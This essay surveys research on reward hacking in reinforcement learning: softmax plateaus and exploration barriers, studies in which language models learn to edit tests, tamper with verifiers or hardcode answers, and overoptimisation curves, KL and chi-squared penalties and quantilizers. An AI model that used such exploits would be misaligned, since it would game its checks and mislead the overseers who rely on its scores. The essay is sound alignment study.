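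*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions that is a good model of metastability. The actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The best action can represent an exploit, the middle one honest success and the worst one failing the task. At first the logit for honest success grows more than four times as fast as the logit for the exploit, mainly because the agent tries honest success five times as often. In the paper, the policy settles near honest success and needs over 7,000 updates to escape. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the policy goes quickly to the exploit. OpenAI's idea of starting its boat-racing agent from human demonstrations relies on this kind of head start, which can keep the agent racing for a long time.

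Another paper by Mei and others, *Escaping the gravitational pull of softmax* (2020), gave the effect its name. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes the two problems that paper found as slow convergence and a "gravity well", meaning that the outcome depends heavily on where training starts.

A good start doesn't always help, however. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions per state on which the plain gradient is very slow, even when gradients are exact and all actions start out equally likely. The number of updates grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The problem is a chain of states in which each main state takes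 at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If one of them took 1,000 units, the states two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

Limited exploration can protect honest work when an exploit needs two steps. Suppose the coding agent must first open the folder that holds the tests, which wastes time and lowers its reward by 0.05, and then edit the tests, which raises its reward by 0.2. It opens the folder with probability 0.01, and once there it edits the tests with probability 10⁻⁴. Opening the folder raises expected reward only if the chance of then editing the tests exceeds 25%. Below that, training discourages opening the folder, so the agent gets fewer and fewer chances to learn that editing the tests raises its reward. A policy that never opens the folder is a true local optimum, because no small change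 improves it.

A softmax policy always opens the folder occasionally, so following the plain gradient eventually leads the agent away from the intended task, but the time this takes is a number with more than a thousand digits. The exact natural gradient takes about 92 units because it corrects for how seldom the agent visits a state. That correction requires knowing what editing the tests would earn in a folder the agent hardly ever opens. A real agent can learn this only by opening the folder and editing the tests, which at first happens in one attempt in a million. Training on a wide mix of tasks could weaken the barrier, since the agent might learn to edit tests on a task where the folder is already open.

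Few designers train with the plain gradient, so these results are less reassuring than they might seem. Li and colleagues point out that natural gradients underlie the widely used PPO and TRPO, and that the number of updates these gradients need doesn't depend on the number of states. Researchers also work on removing plateaus, because plateaus slow learning. Mei and Osband study an update rule that weights each action's contribution by how much better than average the action is and how unlikely it was. In its limiting form, the rule ignores every action that does worse than average. Such actions cause the trap in the three-action example, since they drag down the average and make the second-best action look good. Mei and Osband prove that, near a bad policy, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the currently favoured action and the best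 action.

That bound also has the total probability of all the less favoured actions in its denominator, so the rule doesn't help much when there are only two actions. Escaping from 10⁻⁴ would still take tens of thousands of time units. Mei and Osband also give an exact counterexample in which the rule gets stuck because several states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Still, the rule recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient in an image-recognition test with a small network.

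### One exploit or ten thousand

The agent doesn't reach the two-step exploit because the first step lowers its reward. Honest work is a true local optimum only if every exploit with a higher reward has a similar barrier, so one exploit whose first step doesn't lower reward is enough to prevent this. For this reason, the claim that agents with more possible actions have more ways to leave honest work is persuasive. Suppose there are 10,000 different exploits and the agent tries each with probability 10⁻⁶. It tries some exploit in about 1% of its attempts, so it finds its first one after about 100 attempts on average, compared with a million for any particular one.

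How quickly exploits become common depends on how the network generalises. If it learns each exploit separately, the plain gradient still takes about 5 million units to make any one of them common. If success with one exploit makes the agent more inclined to use them all, they act like a single exploit with a probability of 1%, and the time falls to about 540 units.

More computing power allows more attempts, so a rare exploit is likely to appear sooner. A run of 59,000 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing at least one use of an exploit with probability 10⁻⁶, and a run ten times as long has about a 45% chance. The argument that enough optimisation power will eventually find the exploit is sound, but it doesn't establish when. Limited exploration is good enough in practice if finding the exploit would take longer than any training run anyone will pay for, though designers would have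 to know which exploits are that hard to find.

### Exploits that training barely learned

The research group EleutherAI ran into the exploration barrier while trying to get its models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, plus one secure verifier for comparison. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the verifier calculated the right answers from the same inputs it passed to the submitted code, so the code could change those inputs to cases with known answers. The researchers put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so that a model could at least in principle work out each exploit.

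The experiments mostly used two Qwen 3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits, the training settings, and whether the model got one attempt or several with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were told to look for exploits. In the example run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that inadequate tests missed.

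The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen learned so slowly under reinforcement learning because it tends not to carry hacking over to new problems. That fits the calculation with 10,000 exploits, where the speed depended on whether success with one exploit made the model more likely to try the others.

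The Qwen models could find exploits but rarely tried, so this is evidence that low exploration can keep a capable model on the intended task, at least for as long as EleutherAI had the resources to train. It is much weaker evidence about other models and exploits. *Steering RL Training*, which also uses coding problems, reports that reinforcement learning alone taught Qwen3-4B to hack, although the model hacked at extremely low or undetectable rates before that training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b reliably learned to hack in a varied set of hackable coding environments.

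Sometimes one experiment shows both patterns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to find an expression that reaches a target value, and it can tamper with the files that define and check the problem. Reinforcement learning alone taught Qwen2.5-3B to hack in up to about 60% of attempts. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to hack until the researchers had first fine-tuned it, after which reinforcement learning raised its rate to about 96%. The smaller model mostly changed the target to match an expression it could produce, while the larger one always replaced the checking function with one that returned True.

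Agents can also fall into an attractor without any training updates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play series of text games that contained a planted exploit, and let them keep a memory of earlier games. Three of the five models found the exploit, often only after several games, and once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Each of these three models played only 20 series. A model that used the exploit twice in a series may have been prone to hacking from the start, so the first hack may not fully explain the repetition.

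Limited exploration can't protect against exploits that an agent already uses when training begins. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on small grid worlds designed to expose safety problems. Before any training on the task, the models scored well on the visible reward and badly on hidden safety goals, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

### Planted words

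Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes closest to measuring the escape time directly. The company trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to write short texts and added a hidden reward for using a particular word. In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and the rewarded word varied between runs from natural to odd for such a story. The company recorded how many training steps passed before half of the stories contained the rewarded word.

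The last two columns of the table show what the plain and natural gradient formulas give for the same starting rates, scaled so that both match the result for "forgotten".

| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Plain-gradient formula | Natural-gradient formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 18 |
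| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 421 | 29 |

The natural-gradient formula fits the two more common words almost exactly. The rarer words took longer than it predicts, presumably because the model first had to produce them by chance, but they still took far less time than the plain gradient would need. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still climbing when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows hacking but never rules it out.

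The conclusion seems right for this experiment, but it is based on little data. Every starting rate in the table matches a whole number of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. The exploit was also unusually easy to pick up, because the model could add a word to a story while still doing the task. To cheat, a coding agent has to give up an honest attempt at the task, or at least divert some effort from it.

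Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, using "silver" as the secret word. When the model had to satisfy a long list of writing rules in full to earn any reward, the task was out of reach, and "silver" took over by step 38. When the task was so easy that the model earned full marks from the start, "silver" took over at about step 50. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving, and the takeover came at step 77. The company attributes this pattern to competition between rewards. Its explanation is that while better honest work keeps raising the score, that work accounts for most of the score difference between attempts, so the secret word has less influence on the updates.

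Instructions had less predictable effects. A prompt that told the model not to write about metals brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. The same instruction sped up hacking in a model with 3 billion parameters. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to exploit them anyway during reinforcement learning, and the warning may have removed the need to discover them.

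### Measuring and lengthening the delay

If limited exploration can at most delay reward hacking, the length of the delay matters to developers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs with about 19.3 million attempts in total. The runs trained Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two deliberate flaws. In the first, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will judge the solution but doesn't show it, so the model can write its own easy version. In the second, the model can see some example tests and store their answers. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

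The hacking rate before training didn't determine when onset came. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Onset came earlier when models attempted each problem more times or when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suspect that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already discovered.

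The training method they used, GRPO, may add to both effects. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If one attempt out of G finds an exploit and all the others earn the same reward as each other, its normalised score is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. This score doesn't depend on the size of the extra reward, so an exploit that earns 0.2 more than the other attempts is reinforced as strongly as one that earns 2 more. This is most likely on hard problems, where all the honest attempts fail and earn the same reward.

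Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each problem, and updates them as training would. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for the larger one under training recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate made by running each recipe five times and taking the median.

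They then used the simulator to pick four orderings of the training problems. In real training, hacking set in 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orderings. Just before it set in, the model also solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms. The chosen orderings only delayed hacking, because the flaws remained and exploiting them still earned reward. But developers who watch for hacking and stop training in time can use the longer delay to train a better model. The simulator needs reference runs with the same flaws and a detector that recognises the hacks.

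The simulator also identified individual problems on which hacking did the most to encourage hacking elsewhere. For one of them, the model had written a program that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. In a real network, learning the easiest exploit on the problem most vulnerable to hacking can lead to the other exploits, whereas in the calculation with separate logits, each exploit has to be learned separately.

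When developers don't know about a flaw in advance, they have to estimate the probability that the model will exploit it while that probability is still tiny. In follow-up work, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits, used the copy's reasoning to steer the original model towards them, and calculated from the results how often the original would exploit a flaw unprompted. Early in training, these estimates were orders of magnitude too low. Under the plain gradient, an estimate of p₀ that is 100 times too low makes the expected delay 100 times too long. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses an easier question. It predicts which known flaws in a language-model judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can test the judge before training against it.

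### The price of exploring less

A learner cannot distinguish an exploit from a better honest method by its score. Suppose the coding agent uses a method that succeeds 60% of the time, and once in ten thousand attempts it tries another honest method that succeeds 80% of the time. The gap is again 0.2, so under the plain gradient the agent takes the same 50,000 units to adopt the better method. If the designers make all unusual actions a hundred times rarer, they delay both the exploit and the better method to 5 million units.

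The agent may also get stuck on behavior worse than mediocre work. In the three-action example, plateaus hold a policy near an inferior action, whatever that action is. Holding the claw in front of the camera could be a plateau too, if grasping the ball would score slightly higher but the robot almost never grasps it.

More exploration also has drawbacks. A common method is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes learning converge much faster, but it does so by changing which policy is best. With a bonus weight of 0.05, an exploit whose reward is 0.2 *lower* than that of honest work still appears in 1.8% of attempts, however long training lasts, because the best policy under the bonus includes that much randomness. If developers fixed another flaw and accidentally raised this exploit's reward, the agent would already be using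 the exploit often enough to notice.

Designers can instead reward novelty, but the blog post *Goal Hijacking* warns that an agent might then never finish its task, like the one that paced up and down in front of its goal. If the agent can find a new place at every step, each new place gives a reward of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then exploring forever always has a discounted return of 10, so the reward for reaching the goal must be greater than 10. A bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to a place avoids this problem in a small world, where novelty eventually runs out.

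Designers can do better by helping the agent discover honest methods but not exploits. If they show it examples of the better honest method, and this raises the method's probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², the agent adopts it in about 540 units, while the exploit still needs 50,000. Adopting the method also shrinks the exploit's advantage over honest work. This only works for methods the designers already know.

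## Can limiting optimisation keep the agent close to the intended behaviour?

Designers can't list every exploit, but they often have a policy they trust, such as a model that imitates skilled people. A proxy reward tends to be accurate for that kind of behaviour, because designers had it in mind when they chose the proxy, and less accurate for behaviour nobody imagined. Designers might therefore optimise the proxy a little and then stop, or penalise the agent for moving away from the trusted policy.

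Limiting optimisation is meant to interrupt a pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe, drawing on earlier experiments. The true reward and the proxy rise together at first, then the true reward collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Where the true reward turns

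The coding agent can produce the same curve. Suppose it gets a reward of 0 for submitting nothing, 0.8 on average for working honestly, and a guaranteed 1 for fooling the verifier with a submission that is worthless to the designers. An untrained agent picks each option a third of the time.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats training as movement through the space of visit counts, where each reward function is a direction. For a single decision, the visit counts are the probabilities of the three options (submitting nothing, working honestly and cheating), so the possible policies form a triangle. The paper approximates training by steepest ascent, which moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. Here, that direction takes probability away from submitting nothing and gives twice as much of it to cheating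 as to honest work. Once the probability of submitting nothing reaches zero, the path is at an edge of the triangle and can only follow that edge, replacing honest work with cheating.

| Stage | Nothing | Honest work | Cheating | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

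The true reward rises on the way to the edge because the directions of the two rewards are about 71° apart, less than a right angle. At the edge, the agent can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that runs along it, and moving that way lowers the true reward. Larger environments have many such edges, and the path bends each time it meets one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path. Later stretches therefore run at a wider angle to the proxy's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to decrease along them.

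To find out how often this happens, they generated small grids, trees and random environments, drew a true reward for each, and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and less often when the proxy was close to the true reward. The exact figure depends on the mix of environments they chose, but it suggests the fall is common but not inevitable.

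### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it might run at an angle as large as φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward could then fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Designers can't see the true reward, but they can measure cos φ from how quickly the proxy is rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

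(proxy gain on the next step) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the fastest the proxy could rise per unit of distance if no boundary were in the way.

In the coding example, ‖R‖ is about 0.75 and θ is 71°, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains 0.75 per unit on the way to the edge and only 0.14 along it, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest. The researchers prove that if the gain shrinks along the path, stopping at this point gives the best worst-case result across all the true rewards that fit the bound. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

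However, the agent at the edge still cheats in 56% of its attempts. The rule keeps further training from making things worse, but it can't undo what the agent has already learned. Starting with a more honest agent helps far more. If the agent begins by working honestly in 90% of its attempts and submitting nothing in the rest, the same rule stops it at 93% honest work and 7% cheating, with a true reward of 0.75.

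The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as any compatible true reward would start to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but a bound that is too small removes the protection. In the coding example, any bound above about 11° stops the agent at the edge, while a bound of 10° would let it go on to cheat every time. Designers could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. Estimating visit counts in a large environment is harder, and Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule only in small ones.

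### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured the curve in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold-standard scores. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

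They plotted the gold score against the distance from the starting model, d, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, their formula was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model's size and how much data it was trained on. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e ≈ 2.7 times larger. If α is twice β, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence (d²) of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level by about 55.

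As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning both gained and lost gold score more slowly than best-of-n sampling. Larger language models performed better and gained less from optimisation, but they overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but in that experiment it didn't measurably improve the gold score compared with stopping at the same divergence.

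*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

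### Keeping to familiar situations

Training from a trusted starting policy still requires a way to measure distance from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) first define a reasonable proxy. They call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally, but an agent trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

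Under one definition, a policy is reward hacking if it was optimised for a proxy that tracks the true reward in the situations a reference policy reaches, but earns a lower true reward than that reference policy. This requirement on the proxy is much looser than requiring it to rank policies correctly, which almost no proxy can do. It ignores errors in situations the reference policy never reaches, so designers have to keep the agent out of them.

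Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's true reward. Let g be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. The gain in true return, measured in the same way, is at least

(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the distance between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which are their visit counts scaled to add up to 1. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the agent's share of visits divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the agent's visits, minus 1. If the agent does something the reference policy never does, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no assurance.

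Suppose the coding agent's reference policy works honestly in 89.99% of attempts, submits nothing in 10%, and cheats in 0.01%. The correlation r is then about 0.9991. If the agent always works honestly, the bound guarantees that true return rises by at least 0.077, and it actually rises by 0.080. If the agent always cheats, the bound allows true return to fall by up to 0.72, which is about how much it would fall. Maximising the bound therefore leads to honest work almost all the time.

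The penalty works only if the designers know r well enough. If they set r above roughly 0.99997, maximising the bound would lead to constant cheating. Designers who checked a thousand of the reference policy's attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no cheating, so they might conclude that r is exactly 1 and drop the penalty. Assuming a much lower value, such as 0.9, does little harm in this example because the reference policy already does the right thing most of the time. It would do much more harm on a hard task, where honest success might be as rare in the reference policy as cheating. Both would then have the same score and be the same distance from the reference policy, so they would receive the same penalty.

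### Actions and their consequences

Language-model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues change both parts of this. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, where χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² grows much faster when the agent makes a rare behaviour common. For an exploit that the reference policy uses once in ten thousand attempts, the figures are:

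| Agent's use of the exploit | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 100 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2,499 |

Keeping an agent's actions close to a reference policy's also doesn't ensure that the outcomes stay close. In a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward put weight on saving money on insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, distance in actions and distance in outcomes are the same, but they differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

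A second network estimated the distance between occupancy measures by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands. In the chatbot test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
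| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

With the occupancy penalty, the agent closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tests. In the pandemic test, where the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost, it closed only 11%. The penalty prevented disaster there but kept the agent near a mediocre policy. For these results, the researchers picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers usually can't do.

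### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise for the worst case directly. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these is worst for it. The worst case has an exact formula. In the same units as before, the guaranteed gain is

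r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 1.1, this comes to 0.35, while the earlier bound gives 0.27. Algebra shows that the new bound is never lower, but both become positive at the same point, when g exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²). The new bound therefore guarantees larger improvements without certifying any additional policies.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, the earlier method trained its second network too little to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, so agents still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never reached. Training that network for longer made the earlier method more robust too.

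Across the five test environments, agents trained with the new method had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method, and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns aren't surprising, since the new method trains for them. A more informative test used a thousand randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

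They tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which can be done without knowing the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and that an agent trained on a meaningless proxy will do badly even if it is optimised for the worst case.

### Choosing at random from the best options

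Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler restriction, used by agents she named quantilizers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced her work in *New paper* (2015), with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. The chance of picking each action is proportional to how often the trusted policy would take it.

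A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the trusted policy's actions, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. If harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The bound holds even if nobody knows how harmful each action is, but the trusted policy's expected harm must be low enough to be acceptable when multiplied by 1/q.

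Suppose a trusted programmer writes programs whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy measures quality correctly except for one program in ten thousand, which is a worthless exploit that scores higher than any legitimate program.

| Fraction kept, q | Share of exploits | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.985 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.90 |
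| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

The true reward rises and falls as it does in training, and peaks at a q of about 1.4%. If each exploit also did damage worth a thousand good programs, the programmer's expected damage would be 0.1 per program. Keeping the top 10% would raise it to 1, which is more than any program is worth. Designers therefore have to choose q according to the worst thing the trusted policy might do.

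Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because drawing n programs makes an exploit at most n times as likely to turn up. But the guarantee weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. An agent that samples from the top 10% of actions separately at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. To keep the tenfold bound, it would have to rank whole plans and sample from the top 10% of those.

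### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how often the agent does unusual things, but not how much reward it gets for them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² under the reference policy. An agent could pick a high threshold t and produce answers with errors above t in a fraction 100/t of its attempts.

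| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Added proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 200 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | About 200 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | About 200 | 0.0017 |

The proxy reward rises by the same amount in each row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, the agent's true reward stays close to the reference policy's. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 200 would require a KL divergence of at least 20,000. In this example the χ² divergence stays near 10,000 in every row, so a χ² penalty would still penalise the agent for exploiting extreme errors. With an even heavier tail, such as 1/x^1.5, χ² would shrink as well.

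Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B. Rewards for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would fool Starling, but using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13.

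Light tails don't always prevent overoptimisation, which still occurred in the models that Gao and colleagues trained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in those reward models depended on the true quality of the answers. In their example, the proxy errs only on mediocre answers, and those errors average to zero. Selecting for a very high score then yields mediocre answers.

A bounded reward, such as the coding agent's 0 or 1, rules out this failure. But a share-trading agent's real profits are heavy-tailed, and a bound would remove its incentive to take account of huge gains and losses.

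### When the restriction ends

While a penalty is in force, it can make the intended behaviour a stable attractor. Suppose the coding agent earns an average reward of 0.8 by working honestly and 1 by cheating, and a KL penalty with weight w keeps it near a reference policy that cheats once in ten thousand attempts. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of cheating by e^(0.2/w). With a weight of 0.05, the agent settles at cheating in 0.54% of attempts, and training returns it to that rate if a disturbance raises or lowers it. With a weight of 0.01, it cheats almost every time.

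If developers then remove the penalty of 0.05 and keep training, the agent starts out cheating 54 times as often as the reference policy. Under the plain gradient, cheating would reach 50% after about 970 units of training time, compared with 50,000 if training had started from the reference policy with no penalty.

Designers who want better performance than the trusted policy can offer might instead keep the restriction and make the improved agent the new reference policy. But the bounds on how much more common an exploit can become multiply with each round. With a quantilizer that keeps the top 10%, an exploit that began at one attempt in ten thousand could appear in every attempt after four rounds. To prevent this, people would have to check each new reference policy closely enough to find an exploit that appears in one attempt in a thousand.

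## Would an agent that already values the task avoid exploits by itself?

KL penalties, quantilizers and stopping rules restrain an agent from outside, and they stop working when developers relax them. An agent that cared about producing working programs might restrain itself. It could notice that it can edit the tests, foresee that doing so would leave the program broken, and keep trying to write a working program. Whether such self-maintenance happens depends on what reinforcement learning teaches an agent to want.

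### What reward teaches an agent to want

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. By a reward optimiser he meant an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He doubted that training produces such agents. His argument starts from the order of events, in which an agent acts, reward arrives, and the training algorithm then strengthens whatever computations led to the action.

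In Turner's example, people train an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI tidies up, its network is mostly processing facts about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen tendencies such as picking up things that look like rubbish. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates, and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to tidy up, so an AI that wants tidy rooms has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.

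Critics reply that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about spreading their genes. He added that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

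This shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that valuing the task is likely. When honest work always earns the reward, an agent that wants working programs and an agent that wants reward receive the same updates. If an exploit later earns more reward than honest work, the agent that wants reward uses it, and training favours wanting reward from then on.

Turner has also revised part of the argument. In 2022 he thought an agent early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the walls, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining changes this. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still regards the outcome as an empirical question.

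### An agent with mixed motives

Turner expected agents to care about reward a little, as people care about pleasure, but less than about other things. Even a small interest can matter. Suppose the coding agent values a working program at 1 and the reward itself at w. Honest work succeeds with probability s and brings both, so it is worth s(1 + w). Assume the exploit always fools the verifier (q = 1). It brings only the reward, so it is worth w. The agent cheats when

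w > s/(1 − s).

If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, the agent cheats only if it cares more than four times as much about the reward as about the program. If honest work succeeds 10% of the time, it cheats if it cares more than 0.11 times as much about the reward as about the program. An agent that cares eight times as much about the program as about the reward would therefore cheat on the hard task but not on the easy one. Once an honest attempt has failed for good, any interest in the reward is enough to make the agent cheat, unless it also values something else, such as telling its user the truth about the failure.

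### Never trying the first cigarette

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes calls the kind of restraint Turner described "deliberate incomplete exploration". He has always avoided smoking, for example, because he doesn't want to get addicted. An AI that understood its own training could likewise avoid situations that would score well and reshape its desires.

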